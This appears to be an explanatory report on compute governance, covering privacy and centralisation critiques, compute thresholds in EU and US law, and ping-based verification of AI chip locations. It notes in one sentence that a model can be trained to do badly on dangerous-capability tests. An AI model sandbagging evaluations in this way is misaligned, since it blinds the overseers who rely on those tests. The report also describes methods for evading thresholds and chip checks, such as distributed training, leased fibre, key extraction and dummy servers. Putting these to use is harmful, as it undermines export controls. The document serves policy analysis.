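# Privacy-preserving and minimally invasive designs for compute governance

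## What compute governance is and why its critics fear it

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, needed to build and run it. Developers first train a model, which means creating or changing it, and then run the finished model, which engineers call inference. They train and run the most capable models on AI chips, which are data-centre processors specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. Operators link these chips into clusters of many thousands. A government can gain some control over AI without having to regulate ideas or software if it knows where the chips are, decides who may buy them or sets conditions on their use.

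Several governments already practise compute governance. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported a further step in November 2026, aimed at Chinese users who log in to chips abroad. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Researchers have drafted far more ambitious schemes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey, compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists as many as a hundred policies.

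Critics fear that such schemes could become a surveillance system or give a very small group control over the future of AI.

### Why chips are a point of control

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost and nobody can recall them after publication. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make them easier to govern.

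Large clusters are detectable because they need so much power and space. Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The buildings that house such machines can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Access to chips is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user's job is occupying.

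Compute is countable too. Analysts measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the total:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Sastry and colleagues put the H100's peak at 990 trillion operations per second and assume that a training run achieves 30 percent of it. At that rate, 10,000 H100s working for 90 days perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the 2 × 10²⁵ that outside researchers estimate for GPT-4. An inspector who knows how many chips were available and for how long can therefore rule out some training runs as too large.

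Finally, very few firms make the hardware, so a rule that binds a handful of companies can reach almost every frontier AI chip. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors exceeded 90 percent.

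These properties are weaker in practice than in theory. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Each year, better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Some dangerous capabilities may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took roughly a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. And once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), others can run it on modest hardware. Sastry and colleagues accept these limits and suggest that compute governance may influence when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads.

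### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The same paper groups the possible uses of compute governance into three kinds. One is visibility, which means knowing who is developing what. For instance, cloud companies could report their largest customers, or an international registry could track each chip from factory to data centre. Visibility matters between states as well as within them. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure in Washington for a build-up, and a large foreign cluster of unknown purpose could have the same effect.

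Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. Governments do this when they buy computing time for universities and when they block exports to a rival.

Enforcement means responding to violations or preventing them. A regulator could order a cloud company to cut off a customer. More radically, manufacturers could build chips that cannot link into large clusters, that stop working when a licence lapses, or that start a large training run only after several parties have approved it. Sastry and colleagues call these hardware ideas "highly speculative". Two years later, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would most need, such as meters on the chip and cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model, were the least mature.

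### The insurance argument

Nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. A system for verifying or slowing AI development would spend money and restrict some freedom for little benefit if safety turns out to be easy. But if it turns out to be hard, governments may want to confirm at short notice that a rival's data centres are not running a forbidden training job. The system's insurance value is the harm it could avert if safety is hard, weighted by how likely that is. This value can be large even for someone who thinks safety will probably be easy.

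The main reason to start building before the need is clear is that on-chip mechanisms take years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that they would then take about four more years to spread widely enough. On those figures, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would mature between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes the approach feasible, may not last. Cruder tools need less time, since cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing.

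Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, applies similar reasoning to AI companies, which would regularly disclose how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and outside customers. Auditors would verify the figures. Lifland distinguishes an unconditional slowdown, such as a permanent cap on research compute, from a conditional one that takes effect only if a risk assessment or capability test warrants it. Either kind fails if a company can move the forbidden work to computers the auditors do not monitor, so verification has to be in place first.

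The blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) recommends "low-risk, reversible steps" now and strong measures only when the danger is clear. The case for this approach depends largely on whether the early steps really are reversible. Lifland, for one, wants companies to start slowing down as soon as possible, so the disclosures are also the first step in a larger programme. That position is reasonable, but it gives sceptics reason to doubt that the capacity would go unused until an emergency.

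The comparison to insurance has a deeper flaw, which is that a working system for watching and halting other people's computers creates a danger of its own, whereas a fire policy does not make fires more likely. Someone may misuse the system whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous.

### What the critics fear

Critics fear that compute governance could enable surveillance. Sastry and colleagues concede that people conduct their working, political, medical and private lives through computers, so monitoring computation can expose all of these. Businesses also worry about their secrets. Cloud customers trust their provider not to steal what they run on its machines, and a regulator that collected the details of every frontier project would be a very attractive target for spies.

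*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) criticizes the plan for a US–Chinese agreement in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It supposes a world in which people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. A state with physical access to all AI activity could then see nearly everything of consequence. The critique compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

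Compute governance would be less invasive if an overseer could detect dangerous uses of AI chips and ignore the rest. Supporters often point to uranium, which inspectors have tracked for decades. The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that the analogy fails. Uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor reactors without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, with countless legitimate uses. The essay's author, a specialist in AI workloads who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a mechanism that would identify only the excessively risky uses and keep the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. This informed judgement deserves weight, but it is not a proof, and a working design would refute it.

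The centralisation objection is more about power than knowledge. An official who can switch off chips can use that ability against a competitor or an opponent, and so can a hacker who gains control of it. Companies may influence the regulator to serve their own interests. A rule that requires many parties to approve a training run gives each of them a veto over technical progress, even though it appears to spread power. *Draconian measures* warns that whoever ran a severe global regime could make authoritarian rule permanent, and considers this danger probably greater than the one the regime would be meant to prevent.

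Séb Krier, a critic who once worked for the UK government, also argues that verification schemes are designed to catch parties who break an agreement and do little to catch authorities who abuse it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) quotes his argument at length.

Both objections grow stronger over time. A government that adopts monitoring with privacy guarantees can later drop the guarantees, because the monitoring works without them. The compute needed for training is also falling, and if smaller machines become capable of dangerous training, an overseer must monitor them too to keep the same protection.

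Neither side takes an absolute position. *Draconian measures* accepts some export controls and some identity checks on buyers of compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 report, Heim, Anderljung and two colleagues call compute governance "a double-edged sword" and add that "some things are better ungoverned". They also invite suspicion of their own side, since several people who wrote the report worked at OpenAI. The two sides still disagree about how severe the controls should be and how to build them.

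### Four tests and five guardrails

"Surveillance" and "concentration of power" each bundle together several complaints. It helps to put four separate questions to any proposed system:

- What does the overseer learn? The answer may be a customer's code and data, the number of chips in use, or a bare yes or no.
- Who controls it? One government might hold the power to inspect and to switch off, or several parties might have to agree.
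- Which computers does it cover? A rule might reach a few enormous clusters, every data centre, or eventually laptops.
- How long does it last? This includes how easily its owners can extend it, widen it or strip out its privacy terms.

A design can protect privacy without preventing the concentration of power, or the reverse. A cryptographic check that reveals nothing about a company's work may still leave a single ministry in control of the off switch. An inspectorate that ten countries run jointly divides that control, but it may still be free to read every log.

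Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails, which match the four questions unevenly.

| Guardrail | What it asks for | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale and non-AI compute | Rules for industrial-scale AI computing only, with consumer devices exempt | Which computers? |
| Use privacy-preserving practices and technologies | Narrow disclosure, secure channels and new technical methods of checking | What does the overseer learn? |
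| Control compute only where prevention is justified | Controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, with ordinary penalties for the rest | Which computers, and for which risks? |
| Revisit controlled technologies and thresholds | A review at least once a year | How long? |
| Add substantive and procedural safeguards | Legal limits on controls and on requests for information, plus courts, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and public reports | Who controls it? Also, what does the overseer learn? |

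The guardrails are most specific about scope and privacy. Those on control rely mainly on domestic institutions, which can restrain a government only if it already obeys its courts and do not help settle a dispute between the United States and China. Those on duration call for review, which is weaker than expiry because a regulator that reconsiders a threshold every year can tighten it as well as loosen it, and the power remains if the review never happens.

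### A single bit, and the tools behind it

In discussing their privacy guardrail, Sastry and colleagues suggest that new technology might let a regulator receive "perhaps just a single bit of information that indicates compliance". A bit is a 1 or a 0, so the regulator would learn only "compliant" or "not compliant". Nuclear arms control has a precedent in the information barrier, a device that lets inspectors confirm an agreed fact about a warhead without learning its design.

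Schemes of this kind involve a prover, who operates the chips and claims to follow a rule, and a verifier, who checks the claim. For example, a cloud company (the prover) might state that nobody used its data centre in June for a training run above the legal limit. The regulator (the verifier) would like to test that statement without reading any customer's code.

A hash helps to stop the prover from changing its story. It is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file of any size, and altering a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. In January a company sends the regulator the hash of its training code and keeps the code. In June an inspector asks to see the code, computes the hash again and compares. A match shows that the company has not swapped the file, and until June the regulator had only a meaningless string of characters. (If the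 content is easy to guess, such as a plain yes or no, the verifier could hash both answers and see which one fits. Provers therefore mix in a long random number first.)

A digital signature shows where a message came from. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. If a chip signs the message "chip 4471 ran for 720 hours in June", anyone with the chip's public key can confirm the signature, and the check fails if the operator changes 720 to 72. The signature does not show that the message is true, because a chip with a broken counter will still produce a valid signature on a wrong number.

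With these tools, a designer can at least sketch a system that gives the regulator a single bit. Chips sign hashes of their work as they go, a program checks the full records inside a sealed computer, and only the verdict comes out. The verdict is only as reliable as the records, so the verifier also needs to know that no chips are missing from them. Releasing only one bit protects privacy, but it doesn't limit what rule the program enforces. An update could change the checker from certifying "no training run above the limit" to certifying "no model trained on banned books", and the regulator would still receive one bit.

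## Limiting the rules to the largest clusters and training runs

A checker whose rule can change does less harm if most computers are never subject to it. Lawmakers narrow their rules with a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a rule applies to a developer.

Most thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train one model. A cluster threshold is instead based on the maximum speed of a group of linked chips, in FLOP per second, regardless of how the owner uses them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the compute used in a training run to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, a cluster threshold is based on the car's top speed.

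A regulator can apply a cluster threshold knowing only the number and type of chips and the speed of the links between them. An inspector could get these from purchase records and a walk through the building. A training threshold requires more information, because someone has to identify which operations went into which model. Developers can estimate the number of operations in advance from the size of the model and its training data.

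### The figures in law

The EU's AI Act has the lowest general threshold. Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large dataset), the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning (shorter, later training for particular purposes). Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

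The Commission has been under pressure to change the threshold for over a year. France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). LexisNexis reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

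In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required owners of data centres that met a separate test for clusters to report them to the Department of Commerce. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York amended its law in March 2026, replacing the compute test with a revenue test for deciding which developers carry the heaviest duties, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three serious frontier-AI bills are before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws.

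| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative | In force; the Commission can change the figure |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with a revenue test for the heaviest duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110, training | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | Revoked |
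| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 100 gigabits per second, in a single data centre | Revoked |

### What the thresholds mean in chips and dollars

With the H100's peak of 990 trillion operations per second and 30 percent use, as before, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.30) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 94 million chip-hours

That is about 39,000 H100s working for 100 days. Nvidia's newer B200 has a peak of roughly 2,250 trillion operations per second at the same precision. At the same 30 percent of peak, the run needs 41 million chip-hours, or about 17,000 chips for 100 days. The EU's threshold is a tenth as large, so about 1,700 B200s would reach it in the same time.

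The revoked order's cluster threshold measured speed, so the owner of a slower cluster could still reach the order's training threshold by running the cluster for longer. Reaching the cluster threshold, a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, takes about 101,000 H100s or 44,000 B200s. A company with 39,000 H100s could reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

Sastry and colleagues argue that the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would affect few people because that much cloud compute would cost at least $100 million, which is beyond the reach of any consumer, university lab or start-up. But they based that price on a smaller run, the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated for GPT-4. At their rate of $5.60 per H100-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $520 million, which strengthens their point about the American threshold. At the same rate, reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $52 million,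 which a well-funded start-up could pay.

The same authors estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The share is almost certainly larger today because the AI boom came later. Even a rule that covered every AI chip would leave out nearly all phones, laptops and ordinary servers. However, the share of chips understates how many people's privacy such a rule could affect, because a single model may serve hundreds of millions of people from a few large data centres, and all their conversations pass through the chips there.

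A threshold protects those people because it requires the overseer to know so little. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cloud company could apply identity checks only to direct buyers of very large amounts of compute. It could pick out these buyers by chip-hours, chip type and how the chips are networked, all of which it already records.

### How better algorithms undermine a fixed threshold

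Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Hardware also improves, so a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. They calculate that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, and both rates hold. The table starts from the chip numbers and rental price above.

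| Year | FLOP needed for the same capability | H100s needed for 100 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 39,000 | $520 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 13,000 | $134 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | $34 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 | $9 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 480 | $2.3 million |

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ covers the first developer to build the capability but misses anyone who copies it a year later. If the legislature had left a tenfold margin and chosen 10²⁵, the law would have worked for a little over two years. A regulator could instead lower the threshold each year as the compute needed for the capability falls. By the fourth year, the rule would apply to anyone with 480 chips and $2.3 million, which includes universities and small companies, so the reassurance that it affects only giant firms would no longer be true.

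Evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that this has already happened to the 10²⁶ line. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that some took far less. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI systems that do research to speed up progress further. He also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had escaped regulation because of the 10²⁶ line.

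The disclosure covers one company, and "most" allows exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. Even so, lawmakers chose 10²⁶ to identify the most advanced models, and it now misses some of them.

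How much this matters depends on whether the danger is absolute or relative. The table applies in full to capabilities that are dangerous at a fixed level no matter what anyone else has, such as help with designing a pathogen. Other risks come mainly from whoever is furthest ahead, because nobody has yet studied the newest models or built defences against them. Scher and Thiergart, like Sastry and colleagues, note that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, so those developers are likely to stay in front. A threshold meant to cover only the leaders can therefore rise over time and stay narrow. France and Germany's wish for a higher threshold makes sense if the danger is relative. If it is absolute, it makes sense to want a lower one, as Anthropic does, which since June 2026 has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

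David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers and help the best-funded laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. McCandlish's figures, published four days later, show that most recent Claude models were not trained at that scale, but they do not resolve the concern about costs. McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it trains efficiently and more of its models would come under the rule. That may be so, but Anthropic can also afford legal help with compliance.

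Regulators can lower a compute threshold without covering small firms by adding a cost or revenue test. New York's original act applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and also cost over $100 million to train, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A cost test keeps developers with modest budgets exempt as compute gets cheaper. The revenue test that replaced part of the act has a similar effect, and officials can check revenue without inspecting any computers. But neither test would reliably cover a capable laboratory that spends little or sells nothing, and a revenue test is a poor fit for a government's own programme.

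California may be heading towards broader coverage. In SB 53, the legislature wrote that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). About a year later, the Governor announced recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are not yet law, and safety standards for companies are different from monitoring chips, but they would extend rules beyond the largest projects.

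### Staying below the line

A developer who wants to avoid a threshold need not wait for better algorithms.

Distributed training is the most direct way around cluster thresholds. Engineers usually train a large model in one data centre or a few, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Methods that need less communication let them spread the work across more sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would have about a twentieth of the computing speed set as the cluster threshold in the revoked order. It would draw around 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centres worldwide already had capacity for more than 10 megawatts. An extra cost of 30 percent would hardly deter a government that meant to cheat on a treaty.

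The obvious response is a much lower cluster threshold. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose special controls on any fast-linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, including a requirement to get regular permission from a remote overseer to continue computing. That is about 1,000 H100s, so the rule would cover each of the 20 sites, along with many clusters that nobody suspects of anything. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring the 50 largest data centres might be enough, but that a treaty would more likely have to cover much more compute over time. The problem is milder within a country, where companies generally obey the law and employees can report those that don't. Scher and Thiergart think a focus on large data centres may be enough for domestic rules.

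Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos examine this kind of legal gap, along with the reuse of parts from existing models. Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically less than 1 percent of the amount used for pre-training, Ansari notes. According to *The role of compute thresholds*, current methods of improving a finished model produce gains equivalent to using 5 to 30 times more training compute.

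Lawmakers can close part of this gap by changing what they count. New York's original act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model cost more than $5 million to produce. *Appendixes* would add the large model's training compute to the small one's total. Either rule works only if the regulator can find out where the small model's training data came from. A company's chip records do not contain that information, so the regulator would have to ask about the data, which developers guard closely.

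Specialised biological models raise the same difficulty at a smaller scale. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²³ operations for them, a thousand times lower than the general one, because such models might help someone design a weapon with little compute. Under the assumptions above, 39 H100s could complete such a run in 100 days for about $520,000, which many universities could afford. The lower threshold applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and *The role of compute thresholds* warns that a regulator may struggle to verify how much of the data was biological. Without that condition, a 10²³ threshold would be very broad. Two models had passed it in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time the article appeared.

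Even a threshold of 10²³ may be too high to catch some dangerous programs. The article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that its users set to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents. A compute threshold low enough to catch programs like this would also cover ordinary scientific computing.

The last gap is inference, because a developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the existing rules, found that they all count training compute and none imposes duties based on inference. In its hypothetical example, heavy inference lets a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform at a level that would otherwise need 10²⁶. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out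 that many of these techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference.

That paper suggests a second threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. On the same assumptions, a run of that size costs about $5 million. Developers now routinely train models to reason at length, so the lower threshold would cover a great many models. A regulator could also monitor inference directly, but this would be a much larger undertaking. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites roughly four units of inference compute for each unit of training compute and expects inference's share to grow. Monitoring inference would also extend regulation from a few training projects inside AI companies to everyone else's use of the models.

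### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds know most of this. *The role of compute thresholds* argues that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", followed by tests of the model's capabilities. The tests measure danger more directly, but they are expensive, nobody has standardised them, and they come after the developer has built the model. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities. Compute is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise defend thresholds as an easy if imperfect way to pick out the systems that deserve attention.

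Critics answer that a filter is useful only if it catches the right models. Ansari quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Using a threshold as a first filter handles false alarms much better than misses. If the threshold flags a harmless model, capability tests can clear it and the developer loses some time and money, but if a dangerous model stays under the threshold, nobody is obliged to test it. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold helps only when the Commission has some other reason to look at one, such as an incident or a tip from an employee. Thresholds are therefore a sensible way to decide which large projects deserve closer inspection, but they give little assurance that no dangerous training is taking place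 elsewhere.

AI companies have begun to discuss limits based on pretraining loss, which better algorithms would not erode in the same way. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower score means a more capable model however little compute it took. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and hold at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also harder for an outsider to check than a count of chips, because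 confirming the score requires running the model.

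## Checking where chips are without seeing what they compute

Counting chips is of little use if they can be moved after the inspector leaves. Smugglers often import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and ship them on to China. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described this pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and said that some shipments contain 10,000 chips. Several researchers therefore want a way to check where a chip is after it is sold without revealing what it computes.

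### Timing a reply

The leading method is ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to time the reply. The check has three steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.

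The server picks a new number each time, so an operator cannot record an old answer and play it back.

The time limits the distance because no signal travels faster than light. The message has to go out and return, so:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre, which reduces the limit to roughly 100 km.

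Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and receives a valid reply 12 milliseconds later. The chip is then within 1,800 km of the server, or within 1,200 km if the signal went by fibre. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so the chip is not there.

| City and distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply, vacuum | Fastest possible reply, fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, 310 km | 2.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
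| Bangkok, 1,430 km | 9.5 ms | 14.3 ms |
| Hong Kong, 2,600 km | 17.3 ms | 26 ms |
| Shanghai, 3,800 km | 25.3 ms | 38 ms |

The reply does not show which of the nearer places the chip is in. A reply to a second server, in Bangkok, would place the chip within another circle on the map, and the chip must be where the two circles overlap.

Real replies are slower than those in the table, because cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues and the chip needs time to sign. The delay makes the circle larger, but the circle always contains the chip. On a congested line, a chip that really is in Singapore might take 20 milliseconds to answer. Its circle would have a radius of 3,000 km and include Hong Kong, so the verifier would have to try again or use a closer server. The proposals therefore call for many landmark servers, especially near places where smuggling is common.

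Engineers have already demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips, using servers rented from Google's cloud.

### How a smuggler could cheat

An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply. This doesn't help a smuggler who needs a chip in Shenzhen to look as if it were in Malaysia, because making the chip look nearer would require a signal that travels faster than light.

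Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that fast private connections can shorten reply times and make a chip appear to be in the wrong place. This is a risk if the verifier relies on normal internet speeds instead of the physical limit. Suppose a round trip between Hong Kong and Singapore usually takes 35 milliseconds, and a verifier with a server in Singapore accepts any reply under 30 as proof that a chip is not in Hong Kong. A smuggler with a chip in Hong Kong could lease a direct fibre line, get the time down to nearly 26 milliseconds and pass. A verifier who accepts only replies under 17.3 milliseconds, the least time the speed of light allows, can't be fooled this way, but will fail to clear more chips that are where their owners say they are.

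The check also depends on the key staying in the chip. A thief who extracts the key can copy it to a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which will answer every challenge on time while the chip trains models in Shenzhen. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal that the chip is not in Kuala Lumpur.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might be able to read the key. Each chip has a different key, so an attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip in a shipment, unless the attack exposed a flaw common to all of them.

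An attacker could also take over a landmark server and falsify the times. A chip can answer only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the method gives no warning of a theft from a ship or warehouse. US authorities have covered part of that gap by hiding tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters.

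A smuggler's easiest option is to keep the chip offline. The verifier then knows that the chip has stopped responding but not where it is. It may be in China, broken, or in storage, and someone has to investigate. Chips missing from the verifier's records never receive a challenge.

### What the verifier learns

The verifier learns from each successful check which chip answered, roughly where it was and when. It also learns that the chip had power and a connection, and may see the network address the reply came from. It does not learn the exact building, and it sees none of the chip's code, data or models. The check also does not show who is using the chip or how heavily.

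Frequent checks would reveal somewhat more, such as when a data centre shuts down or moves its equipment. The most sensitive information would probably be in the registry of who owns each chip and where it should be, because a full registry would show the size and location of every company's computing fleet.

Location checks cannot detect remote use. A developer in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips will pass every location check. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained of this kind of remote access in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). To detect such access, an overseer has to look at customers or workloads.

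### Satellites, inspectors and neighbouring chips

GPS is far more precise than a ping, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne (2024) set out the case for timing replies. They considered the loss of precision acceptable because export controls depend mainly on which country a chip is in.

Inspectors can check for chips in person. Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective but invasive, and expensive enough that governments should save them for risky exports. Visitors see the inside of the facility and its inventory, which a ping does not show, but they can be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's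 labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection.

Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor give staff unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. They rate video inspections as moderately effective.

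They rate random returns more highly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. If a fraction f of the chips has disappeared and BIS asks for n of them, then:

chance of asking for at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

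Four requests have a 94 percent chance of exposing the theft if half the chips are gone, but BIS needs 22 requests for a 90 percent chance if a tenth are gone. Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to the normal work of replacing failed chips, which comes to about nine a year in a fleet of 2,000. A few requests would add little, but 22 at a site of that size would more than triple the work.

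Neighbouring chips could also time one another's replies. A round trip of one microsecond means that two chips are at most 150 metres apart. If a landmark server has located one chip in a hall, very fast replies from the others would show that they are there too. This would require fewer long-distance checks and make it harder to remove part of a cluster unnoticed. However, producing a digital signature usually takes far longer than a microsecond, so the chips would need special circuits that answer instantly with a few prepared bits and sign the exchange afterwards. Unlike ordinary pings, these measurements would also show the verifier which chips sit together, and therefore how large each cluster is.

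### Fingerprints instead of keys

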